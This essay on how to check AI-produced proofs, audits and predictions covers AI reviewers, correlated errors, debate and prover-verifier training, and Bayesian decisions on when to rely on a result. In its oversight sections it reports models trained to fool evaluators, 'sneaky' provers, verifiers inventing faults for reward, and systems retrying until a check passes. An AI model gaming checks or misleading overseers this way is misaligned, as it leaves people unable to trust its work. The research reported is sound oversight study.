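AI systems can also do the reviewing. On 20 November 2026, hours after Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof under the title "Hurried Announcement". Masullo had worked on it for about 12 years, according to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026). Masullo's adviser, Brian Conrad, had been reading it closely for months. Conrad and Vakil had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year and announce the proof only after enough experts had checked it.

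According to Torres, about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil wrote that readers had already told him of problems they had found using various AI models. One key calculation looked wrong, and one inference failed. The part that should have reached the final conclusion contained only placeholder text. Conrad later said that the draft was being heavily revised.

This was fast, but it wasn't a fair comparison of AI and human readers, because Masullo already knew that the draft contained many errors, Conrad may have found some of them himself, and a person could easily notice the missing ending. The case is more useful for showing how AI and experts can divide the work. Few people could follow all 940 pages, but once a model has pointed to a calculation, a number theorist can check it without following the rest.

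The same method works outside mathematics. For *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked ChatGPT 5 to find an error in each day's featured article for a month from 5 October 2025. Bayer, who has edited Wikipedia since 2003, judged that it had found a valid error in 28 of 31 articles. In December 2025, Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported a similar test, in which a GPT-5 program checked the formulas, calculations and tables in published AI research. Human experts examined 316 of the possible errors it flagged and confirmed 263, or 83%.

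A specialist needs little trust in an AI reviewer that reports an error, because if the report is right, the specialist can see the mistake regardless of the model's reputation. A false report only wastes the time spent checking it.

### Google DeepMind's audit of published papers

Google DeepMind applied this idea on a far larger scale in early December 2026, when it released Formal Papers, a collection of mathematics and computer science papers that its Gemini 4 model had translated into Lean. miho's *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku* gives the number of papers as 25,031, while Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites a survey that found 27,939. According to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), the records for 1,109 papers include "refuted key results", which is about 4% of the collection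 on either count. About another 75% carry remarks about smaller discrepancies.

When Gemini could not prove a formal statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and had Lean check it. One paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits its data, always has a minimum. A function such as e^(−*x*) approaches 0 as *x* grows but never reaches it, so it has no minimum. Several of the paper's theorems relied on the assumption. Gemini added the missing condition and proved a corrected version, so the authors could repair the gap.

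Two other complaints, both described by miho, look more serious. A 2025 article in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* states that certain averages approach 1, but in Gemini's counterexample their real part stays at one half. Gemini repaired that argument, then found other problems in the article that it could not repair. A paper at ICALP, a refereed computer science conference, claims that adding a rule to a proof system makes it more powerful. Gemini objected that the rule adds no power because it already follows from the original ones. The objection affects three of the paper's claims.

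The evidence does not show that 4% of the papers are wrong. The records 新智元 examined are labelled "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", the latter meaning that nobody had yet asked the authors. According to the notice on Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, the kernel has checked the proofs, but people still need to verify that the formal statements match the papers. A counterexample may refute only Gemini's misreading of a theorem, an old version of the paper, or a theorem whose author left an obvious condition unstated.

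The 4% figure fits very different rates of real error. Both columns below describe 1,000 papers, and all the numbers are invented:

| | If real errors are rare | If real errors are common |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a false key result | 20 | 50 |
| False results that the AI refutes (60%) | 12 | 30 |
| Correct papers that the AI mistakenly "refutes" | 29 | 10 |
| Total "refuted" | 41 | 40 |
| Share of refutations that are real | 29% | 75% |

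Somebody could find out which column is more accurate by choosing 100 of the 1,109 papers at random and asking their authors and an outside specialist to judge each counterexample. Each counterexample comes with a Lean proof, so they would only have to compare the formal statement with the paper.

The audit has not certified the other 96% either. When a paper relies on a known theorem that Lean lacks, the project adds that theorem as an axiom, called a "megatheorem", so some of the proofs hold only if Gemini stated those theorems correctly. The written arguments may also contain errors that the translation removed, like the wrong factorisation in the example from Bastounis and colleagues.

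A capable translator makes this problem worse. Math, Inc. gave its Gauss system only a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. Scientific American reports that the company's systems can also detect and correct minor errors in papers. Such corrections help a mathematician who wants the theorem, but they could mislead someone checking whether the published argument is right, unless the system lists every correction it makes.

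### What a clean report is worth

If an AI reviewer finds no errors, a specialist has no findings to check. As with a security scan that finds no flaws, the value of the report depends on how many errors the reviewer usually misses.

Researchers can measure this with papers whose errors they already know. In May 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues published SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them, and only 6% of the errors it reported were on the list. The 6% may be too low, since some of the other reported errors could have been real ones that nobody had noticed. The method still works for current models, but they are much better than o3, so neither figure describes them.

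A specialist can run a small version of this test. Suppose a colleague inserts one plausible mistake into each of 50 correct proofs, mixes them with 50 unaltered ones, and gives all 100 to the AI reviewer. If it catches 45 of the 50 mistakes, *d* is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. A clean report would then divide the odds of error by about 10, though the true factor could be from 5 to 30. The unaltered proofs show how often the reviewer raises false alarms. The test's main weakness is that a colleague's invented mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones a strong AI system makes.

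An AI reviewer can also find a subtle mistake and miss a basic one. In September the mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a paper with a counterexample to a lemma in one of their articles. They suspected that the sender had used AI. The lemma was wrong, but the main theorem of that section didn't need it. The sender had missed an incorrect description of a key definition that every later result relied on, and the journal's referee had apparently missed it too. Anyone who took the sender's paper as a complete list of errors would have corrected the lemma and left the definition wrong.

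Masullo's draft is another example. Readers using AI found a few problems in the first hours, and the volunteers who later translated it into Lean found 293 false statements.

### How often models make the same mistake

If experts ask several AI reviewers to check a result, the reviewers may all miss the same errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend that year, and also found that a model acting as judge tends to favour models that make similar mistakes to its own.

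Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of fatal errors. If they miss errors independently, both miss 4%, and two clean reports divide the odds of error by 25. If the second reviewer misses half of whatever the first one misses, both miss 10%, and the two reports divide the odds by only 10. Nobody can tell which case applies from the two models' separate scores, so a test with planted errors has to count how often both miss the error in the same proof.

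Proofreading gives a more encouraging result. Logic Matters' *Proof-reading, with a bit of help from LLMs* describes a category theory textbook that three language models, including an earlier Claude, had already checked. A newer Claude still found more errors. Gemini, working from the same uncorrected files, found errors that Claude had missed, and fewer than half of the errors were on both lists.

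Low overlap means the extra reviewer was worth having, but it also suggests that many errors remain. If each model had found 30 errors and 12 were on both lists, the method ecologists use to estimate fish populations would give a total of 30 × 30 / 12 = 75 errors. The two lists together would contain only 48, leaving 27 unfound. The real number left is probably higher, since both models are likely to miss the most obscure errors.

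Giving the reviewers different jobs probably helps more than adding copies. One can search for counterexamples by computer while another compares each citation with the original theorem. A third can try to prove the result from its statement alone.

### Judging which research is good

AI reviewers are weakest where nobody can produce a counterexample. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, which tests judgement about AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model must choose the one experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with the researchers' estimate of 77% for humans.

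With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%. Guessing will usually produce a score between 40% and 60%, so a result slightly below half may be bad luck. But if this kind of judgement improved along with the models' mathematics, the newer ones should have done better.

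The experts' labels are not certain either, as the 77% for humans indicates. A model could in principle disagree with experts because it is right and they are wrong, but nobody can tell that from the test. This is the difficulty with using AI to review work that people can't judge.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed that a person could judge a stronger system by having it argue with an equally strong opponent. The idea is easiest to see with a proof of 1,024 steps:

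1. One AI system defends the proof and the other attacks it.
2. The defender states exactly what the proof has established by the halfway point.
3. The attacker says which half contains an error.
4. They do the same with that half, and continue until a single step is left, which takes ten rounds.
5. A person judges that step, and its outcome decides the debate.

Developers reward both systems for winning. If the proof is right and the defender describes it accurately, every step is correct, so the attacker must eventually object to a correct step. If the proof is wrong and the attacker knows where, it can lead the judge to the error. Either way, the dishonest side eventually has to defend a false claim small enough for a person to judge. Honesty should therefore be the better strategy, and developers who reward winning might get honest systems.

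In support of this, Irving and his colleagues proved that a judge with limited time could settle any question in a class called PSPACE if the debaters were perfect. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is much larger than NP, the class of questions whose answers come with a short certificate.

In their first toy experiment, a simple program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random, and 89% of the time when two AI debaters took turns choosing them, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

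In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a way for the dishonest side to win a debate. It presents a long argument containing an error that neither debater can find. If one of 50 steps is wrong and nobody knows which, each step has a 98% chance of being right, so the honest debater can't point to one that looks bad. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater would say the same about a correct argument.

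Experiments with people then gave mixed results. In two 2022 experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, reading arguments for rival answers didn't help people answer hard questions about a story they had too little time to read. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with human debaters who knew the story and judges who didn't. Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges got 88% right after a debate, compared with 60% without any help.

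These judges were able to answer the questions but hadn't read the story, which debaters could quote to them. A mathematician who can't follow a proof is in a worse position, because they already have the whole text. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks in 2024, debate clearly helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. On mathematics and other tasks without hidden information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

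Results from 2025 showed that debate can help people judge AI claims but is unreliable when the AI is much stronger than its overseer. Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed factual claims about 10% more accurately with two opposing AI advisers than with one. Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how oversight fares as the overseer falls behind. They used a gap of 400 Elo points, at which a chess player would expect to score about 9% against the stronger opponent. The weaker overseer succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game and at most 14% of the time in three others, including one about finding backdoors in code.

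Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed an answer to the hidden-error problem the same year. Their "estimator" assigns each step a probability of being correct, and the "prover" has to show that some of those probabilities are wrong. An honest estimator can assign 98% to each of the 50 steps, which implies that the whole argument is doubtful, without having to find the error. They proved that the honest side wins without needing far more computing power than its opponent, but only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Proofs often fail that condition because one wrong step among thousands can ruin them.

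By 2026 developers routinely had models check one another's work, but the results don't isolate the effect of debate. In the third First Proof round, one system that combined GPT-6 Astra with other models did better than GPT-6 Astra alone, and another did worse.

### Training a prover against a verifier

Another approach trains the system to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed such "prover–verifier games" in 2021. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried one on school mathematics problems:

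1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is right.
2. A larger model plays a "helpful" prover and earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. It also plays a "sneaky" prover and earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier learns from both kinds of solution, and the cycle starts again.

Each trick that fools the verifier is used to train it in the next round, so wrong solutions should become increasingly hard to disguise, while a correct solution only has to be clear.

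The verifier became harder to fool, and people working under a time limit got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so training one model against another had produced mistakes that people found more convincing. Also, a model rewarded for both clarity and correctness gained only about half as much accuracy as one rewarded for correctness alone.

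In November 2025, DeepSeek applied the idea to much harder problems with DeepSeekMath-V2. Its verifier reads a written proof, lists the faults and gives a grade. The developers noticed that a verifier could earn rewards by giving a bad proof the right grade and inventing faults, so they trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real. The average quality score of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96. DeepSeek then rewarded the prover for writing good proofs and for assessing its own proofs accurately. The prover solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

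The extra check covers only the faults that the verifier lists. Faults it missed were found only because human experts had graded proofs for the verifier to learn from, and experts can't grade a proof they don't understand.

### From checkable problems to uncheckable ones

When specialists can't check a result directly, they can still consider how the system did on problems that people could check. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this kind of inference for computer simulations in 2018 and called their view computational reliabilism. It extends Goldman's theory of knowledge, in which a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. Under computational reliabilism, a person needs good reasons to think a simulation is reliable to be justified in believing its result, but doesn't have to follow every step.

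Durán and Formanek named four sources of reasons to trust a result. Two of them, comparison with known results and a history of successes and failures, still work when the AI is better than its reviewers. The third is robustness, meaning that different models or settings give the same answer, but this is weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes. The fourth is expert knowledge, which the specialist lacks here.

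Philosophers have long objected that every process belongs to many types, each with its own success rate. The process that produced a proof could be classed as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Astra working on number theory, or GPT-6 Astra writing proofs longer than 100 pages. This is the reference class problem, and it is harder here because there is no track record for the class the specialist most wants, proofs that nobody can check.

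Errors may also be more likely on problems that reviewers can't check. Suppose a system's ten-page proofs are right 98% of the time and every page carries the same risk of error. A 500-page proof would then be right with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the system's excellent record on short proofs would be a poor guide to the long one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in November 2026 of a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This is probably partly because developers can automatically reward a model when a kernel accepts its proof, but have no comparable signal for a good research plan. The results above are consistent with such a gap. GPT-6 Astra got 70% of the third First Proof round right, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below 50% on TASTE, so it would have been a serious mistake to infer good research judgement from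 good proofs.

A more serious problem arises if developers have trained the system to pass the checks that make up its record, because the record can then improve even if the system does not. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues rewarded language models for answers that human evaluators approved. The models became no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming tasks.

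Even without such training, a system can search for an answer that passes. If a check accepts a share *f* of wrong answers, and the system makes *N* unrelated attempts until one gets through, then

chance that a wrong answer passes = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If an AI reviewer accepts 5% of wrong proofs, a system that makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting a wrong proof accepted. With a check that accepts only one wrong proof in a million, the chance over 20 attempts is one in 50,000. A specialist should therefore ask whether the system had access to the reviewer while it was working, and keep at least one reviewer that the system could not access.

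The most informative record consists of results that nobody could check when the AI system announced them but that have since been settled. The 67.2% figure for the zeta function's zeros had a Lean proof from the start, so confirming it in November was weak evidence of how far to trust unchecked work. A written proof that an AI system dates in January, and that is translated into Lean the following autumn, is stronger evidence. Somebody has to list every such claim before its outcome is known, including those that later turn out wrong or are never settled.

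A specialist who can't wait that long can hide some test questions among the real ones. A chemist who wants predictions for 50 unknown compounds could add ten that a colleague has made but not published. If the system can't distinguish the test compounds from the others and gets eight of the ten right, the chemist has an estimate of its accuracy on compounds of that kind within an afternoon.

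## Combining the evidence and deciding how much to rest on it

A specialist who has run several checks on an AI result still needs one probability and then a decision. The checks differ in what they can establish and in how they go wrong:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Cost | Main route to false acceptance | Dependence on the reviewer's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
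| Formal verification | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement matches the claim | Minutes to days of computing, once a formal proof exists | A wrong formal statement | Low for the proof, high for reading the statement |
| Direct test, such as multiplying factors or running an exploit | This particular claim is true | How serious it is, and whether other flaws exist | Seconds to hours | The test causes the effect it was meant to detect | Low |
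| Refereeing | A reader found no error | Errors the reader missed | Days to months of a specialist's time | A subtle error in a step the referee skimmed | High |
| Replication | The same result appears in other hands | Whether it is new, and whether both laboratories read it correctly | Often as much as the original work | Both laboratories misread the same measurement | Moderate |
| Reputation | The source has usually been right, or would lose by being wrong | Whether this result is right | Minutes to hours | A good record on easier problems | Moderate |

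Two checks from different rows usually provide more evidence than two from the same row. For example, a mathematician who reads a formal statement may notice that it omits a condition, which checking the proof with a second kernel can't reveal.

If a result starts at even odds of being correct and passes two checks, one that multiplies its odds by 10 and another that multiplies them by 5, Bayes' rule gives final odds of 50 to 1, or about 98%. The second factor has to be measured on results that have already passed the first check, because a referee who catches 80% of the errors in unreviewed manuscripts may catch a much smaller share of the errors that an AI reviewer has missed.

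### Shared failures

If two proof checkers each accept one false proof in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will accept one in a million. Now add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared failure, such as a bug that one checker inherited from the other. The chance that both accept a false proof becomes roughly

1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/9,900

which is about a hundred times higher. A third checker with the same inherited bug would remove most of the second term and leave the first untouched.

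Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated such a floor for a standard test of whether a number is prime. Each round of the test wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should let through no more than one in 2^128. But a stray memory error could change the program so that it passes every number. They estimated the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion for a program that stays in ordinary memory for a month. After 21 rounds the test's own error is already smaller than that, so error-correcting memory would improve reliability far more than the other 43 rounds, which add almost nothing.

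Even checkers that share no code can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that 1% of problems are hard, and that two programs each fail on a random tenth of the hard problems and never on the easy ones. Each program fails on one problem in 1,000, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one in a million. Instead, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of problems, or one in 10,000.

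Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, which ran it on a million more.

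Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 127 tests.

About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0° and 0.1° differ by only 0.0000015, which a program with limited precision may treat as zero. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

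Supporters of this kind of redundancy criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of inaccuracy. The two had cautioned in their original paper that the result might not extend beyond this one program. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages, using models from several companies. On 429 of a million tests, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

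The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. The points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all of them has a radius of 5.05.

Ron and colleagues also let the programs vote in groups of three. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. This was a worthwhile improvement, but the average would have fallen to about 0.3 if the programs had failed independently. It fell less because voting removed only the mistakes that a single program made, not the ones that programs had in common.

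Combining answers from different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was under 30% of that. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt, so a specialist who wants a second AI opinion should change the model before rephrasing the question.

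Changing the model doesn't help if the fault is in the data. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (Kim, 2026), 16 copies of one AI agent each spent a week searching a database of 12,499 porous crystals for the best material for storing methane. They searched in very different ways, but 15 chose the same defective entry. Somebody preparing the database had deleted charged ions from the crystal along with the solvent, leaving gaps that looked like storage space.

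Eight of the agents had to rerun their final calculation from saved files, and each got the same answer as before. One agent noticed that the copper atoms carried an unbalanced charge of +8, but assumed that balancing ions were present when the file lacked them. A comparison with the published crystal structure could have exposed the error, unlike more runs. The agents' agreement still had some value, since the nine best sound materials in a separate calculation had all appeared in at least one agent's report.

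Complete agreement can even be a sign of a flawed process. In an example from Gunn and colleagues, a witness at an identity parade picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. One parade in 100 is so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, guilt is 94% likely if three witnesses all pick the suspect but only 59% likely if ten do, because ten witnesses at a properly run parade would almost never all agree. The same reasoning applies to ten referees who all praise a difficult paper, but not to proof checkers, since good ones should all accept every correct proof.

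It is very hard to confirm that checkers fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify this assumption when failures must be extremely rare. To be 95% confident that two kernels would both accept fewer than one false proof in a million, someone would have to test about three million false proofs and find none that both accept. The figure of one in a million is therefore an assumption, and one in 10,000 is a more cautious one.

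### The weakest link

A Lean check supports a theorem only if the formal statement is right and the proof is valid. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the statement is wrong and a 0.01% chance that the kernels have accepted an invalid proof:

| What the specialist has | Statement wrong | Invalid proof accepted | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kernels and one reader of the statement | 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% |
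| A perfect kernel and one reader | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Two kernels and a second, independent reader | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.11% |

Even a perfect kernel would hardly change the total, but a second reader who catches nine in ten of the remaining mistakes would cut it by almost 90%.

In practice, the statement does seem to be the weaker part. *FormalTCS* (2026) reports that experts revised 31% of the formal theorem statements written by AI systems, compared with 15% of the formal proofs. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 formal statements. People review each statement before it is added, but contributors have since fixed 291 wrong ones, or about 4% of the current total. Competent reviewers therefore miss some mistakes, though this figure doesn't measure how many remain.

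It helps if other people wrote the statement before anyone had a proof. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes code used the statement already in this collection, with only minor changes, such as to notation, so nobody could have adjusted its meaning to suit the proof.

The mistake may also be in the original text. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found that the source of one problem, about the whole-number solutions of an equation, had swapped two variables, so a faithful translation would have produced a false theorem.

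### When the argument about the risk is wrong

A calculation that combines checks is itself an argument, and may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in reports about possible catastrophes. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives the chance only on the condition that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

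P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

In one example, one argument in 1,000 is flawed, and the chance of disaster if this argument is flawed is also one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is then one in a million, so the overall chance of disaster is about a thousand times what the report stated.

An error rate of one flawed argument in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examined an argument, about 30 steps long, that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory was safe. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the whole argument fails. The collider ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in the argument.

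A mathematician might calculate that a theorem has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being false if the reasoning about the checks is sound. She might also allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that she has overlooked something in that reasoning, and a 1 in 10 chance that the theorem is false if she has. The overall chance that the theorem is false is then about 1 in 10,000, and the original calculation hardly affects it.

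Ord and colleagues argue convincingly that allowing for a flawed argument should raise an extremely low risk estimate, even though the flaw could have led the argument to overstate the risk, because almost any other value is higher. For the same reason, the correction rarely matters for ordinary results, and a paper with a 5% chance of error still has about a 5% chance after the same allowance.

A second argument that doesn't rely on the first reduces the risk of accepting a false result, because both would have to fail. A short proof by hand is therefore valuable even when a Lean proof exists.

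### A theorem, a compound and a bug report

Reaching a final probability in a case usually requires guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who manage risk can't avoid imprecise and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the choices. A specialist should mark the guesses and find out which ones affect the answer.

Consider first a new theorem whose AI-written proof Lean accepts. The starting chance that it is wrong is 10%, the rough estimate for OpenAI's October papers without Lean code. Assume that the kernels accept one false proof in 10,000. If the formal statement is right, the chance that the theorem is wrong falls to about 0.001%. If the statement is wrong, assume that the Lean check provides no support, which leaves the chance at 10%. Ord and colleagues' formula applies, with *A* now meaning that the formal statement is right. For a 1% chance of a wrong statement,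 also assumed,

P(theorem wrong) = 0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The theorem is about 99.9% likely to be right. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the statement:

| Who has read the formal statement | Chance it is wrong | Chance the theorem is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and an AI system wrote it | 31%, the revision rate in *FormalTCS* | 3.1% |
| One specialist | 1% (assumed) | 0.1% |
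| Many experts, over several years | 0.01% (assumed) | 0.002% |

For a famous open problem, the figure in the first row should be much higher, because a wrong statement may be the only version that is easy to prove.

Next, suppose an AI system predicted a compound, one laboratory reports making it, and there is a 30% chance that the laboratory identified it correctly. The researchers then fit the diffraction pattern with both an ordered and a disordered structure, and the ordered one fits clearly better. If this happens for 80% of correct identifications and 20% of wrong ones, the odds that the identification is correct rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 63%.

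The compound must also be new. Of the eight ordered compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made after a database search, five were new. Another group they cite made seven of its 16 targets, six of which had already been reported. The more favourable record, five of eight, gives a 62.5% chance that the compound is new at this stage. If a thorough search would find 80% of earlier reports, and it finds none, that chance rises to 89%.

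| Evidence so far | Correctly identified | Correctly identified and new |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's report | 30% | 27% |
| The ordered structure fits clearly better | 63% | 56% |
| A second laboratory repeats the synthesis and measures it with X-rays | 86% | 77% |
| The second laboratory uses neutrons instead | 96% | 86% |

Every figure in the right-hand column includes the literature search. The last two rows assume that a repeat succeeds for 70% of correct identifications. They also assume that it succeeds for 20% of wrong identifications that passed the first fit if it uses X-rays, and for 5% if it uses neutrons. The X-ray figure is higher because a structure that misled one laboratory may mislead another using the same method.

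If the X-ray repeat failed, the chance that the identification is correct would fall from 63% to 39%, so the first laboratory could still well be right. *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?* (2026), a review of two widely used methods for making materials, found that papers often omit details that another laboratory would need to repeat the work.

The last case is a bug report from a stranger using a chatbot, with no test included. The starting point is curl's rate in 2025, when about 5% of reports described a real vulnerability. If, as before, 90% of correct reports include a working test and 0.5% of wrong ones include something that appears to work, the lack of a test divides the odds by about 10, and the chance that the report is right falls to 0.5%.

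The maintainer spends five minutes reading the code and finds the missing check that the report describes. If this happens for 90% of correct reports and 10% of wrong ones, the chance that the report is correct rises to about 4.5%. If the maintainer then writes a test that triggers the fault, the chance rises to 85%, assuming that such a test might succeed for 60% of correct reports and appear to succeed for 0.5% of wrong ones.

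The missing test counts so heavily only because most correct reports are assumed to have one. If only 30% had one, its absence would lower the chance that a report is correct from 5% to 3.6%. Some tools can rarely supply a certificate. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on collections of Lean problems and got 4,833 warnings, only 398 of which included a proof that something was wrong. Since most warnings came without a proof, the lack of one should not have counted for much against a warning.

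### When to rely on a result

How high the probability needs to be depends on what somebody wants to do with the result. If relying on it brings a gain *G* when it is right and a loss *L* when it is wrong, then relying on it is better than doing nothing if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, where *p* is the chance that it is right. Rearranging gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*

In words, rely on the result when the odds that it is right exceed the loss divided by the gain. With invented gains and losses, the required probability varies enormously:

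| Decision | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend an hour on a bug report | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Withdraw a cipher nobody uses yet, because of an AI's attack | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Build a long paper on a new theorem | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| Deploy a cipher because an AI found no attack | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The maintainer should therefore set aside the bug report when it has a 0.5% chance of being right, but spend an hour on it once a quick look has raised that chance to 4.5%. The report is still very probably wrong, but a wasted hour is a small loss compared with leaving a serious fault in place.

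The same asymmetry made it easy for HAWK's designers to withdraw it within a day. If the attack had been wrong, they would have lost some time and perhaps their place in a competition. A 95% chance that the attack worked would have been more than enough to justify withdrawal. If banks and governments had already been using HAWK, withdrawing it would have been much more disruptive and the designers would have needed stronger evidence, though leaving a broken cipher in use would have been harmful too.

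Deploying a new cipher is much riskier. The gain over an existing cipher may only be slightly shorter signatures, while an undiscovered weakness could expose everyone who uses it. A 95% chance that the cipher is secure isn't nearly enough. A higher probability is also hard to reach, since an AI system's failure to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists.

Often the best choice is to pay for another check. Suppose a company would gain $100,000 from developing the new compound if the claim is right and lose $200,000 if it is wrong. The company needs odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, so 56% isn't enough. A second laboratory offers to repeat the synthesis, using X-rays, for $10,000. The repeat has about a 52% chance of success, and after a success the project would be worth about $30,000 on average. The company should accept, because the repeat is worth about $15,000 to it, more than the $10,000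 price. By contrast, a mathematician who needs 95% confidence and already has 99.9% doesn't need another kernel run.

The rule treats a small chance of a very large loss as equivalent to a certain loss of the average amount. Ord and colleagues note that some people think society should be more cautious than this about disasters, which would raise the required probability further. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses the opposite worry, that anyone could block any action by alleging a large enough loss. Ord and colleagues answer that if an action has no plausible way of causing the disaster, not acting is just as likely to cause it, so the two possibilities cancel out.

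### Using a result provisionally

A specialist can also reduce the possible loss. If a company can switch back to an old cipher within an hour, deploying the new one might risk a loss of 10 instead of 1,000, which would lower the required probability from 99.9% to 91%.

A bank can avoid depending entirely on a new signature scheme by requiring two signatures on every message, one from the old scheme and one from the new. A forger then has to break both. The drawback is that messages are longer and take more time to check.

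Mathematicians limit the damage from a wrong result by stating what their work depends on. Authors who had written "assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis" made it easy to see which theorems lost their support when the hypothesis was refuted. In Lean, an author can make an uncertain result an explicit assumption of a theorem. Anyone who later proves the result can supply the proof, and if somebody refutes it, readers know what to discard. This matters more when a paper relies on many results. If it relies on five, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, there is only about a 90% chance that all five are right.

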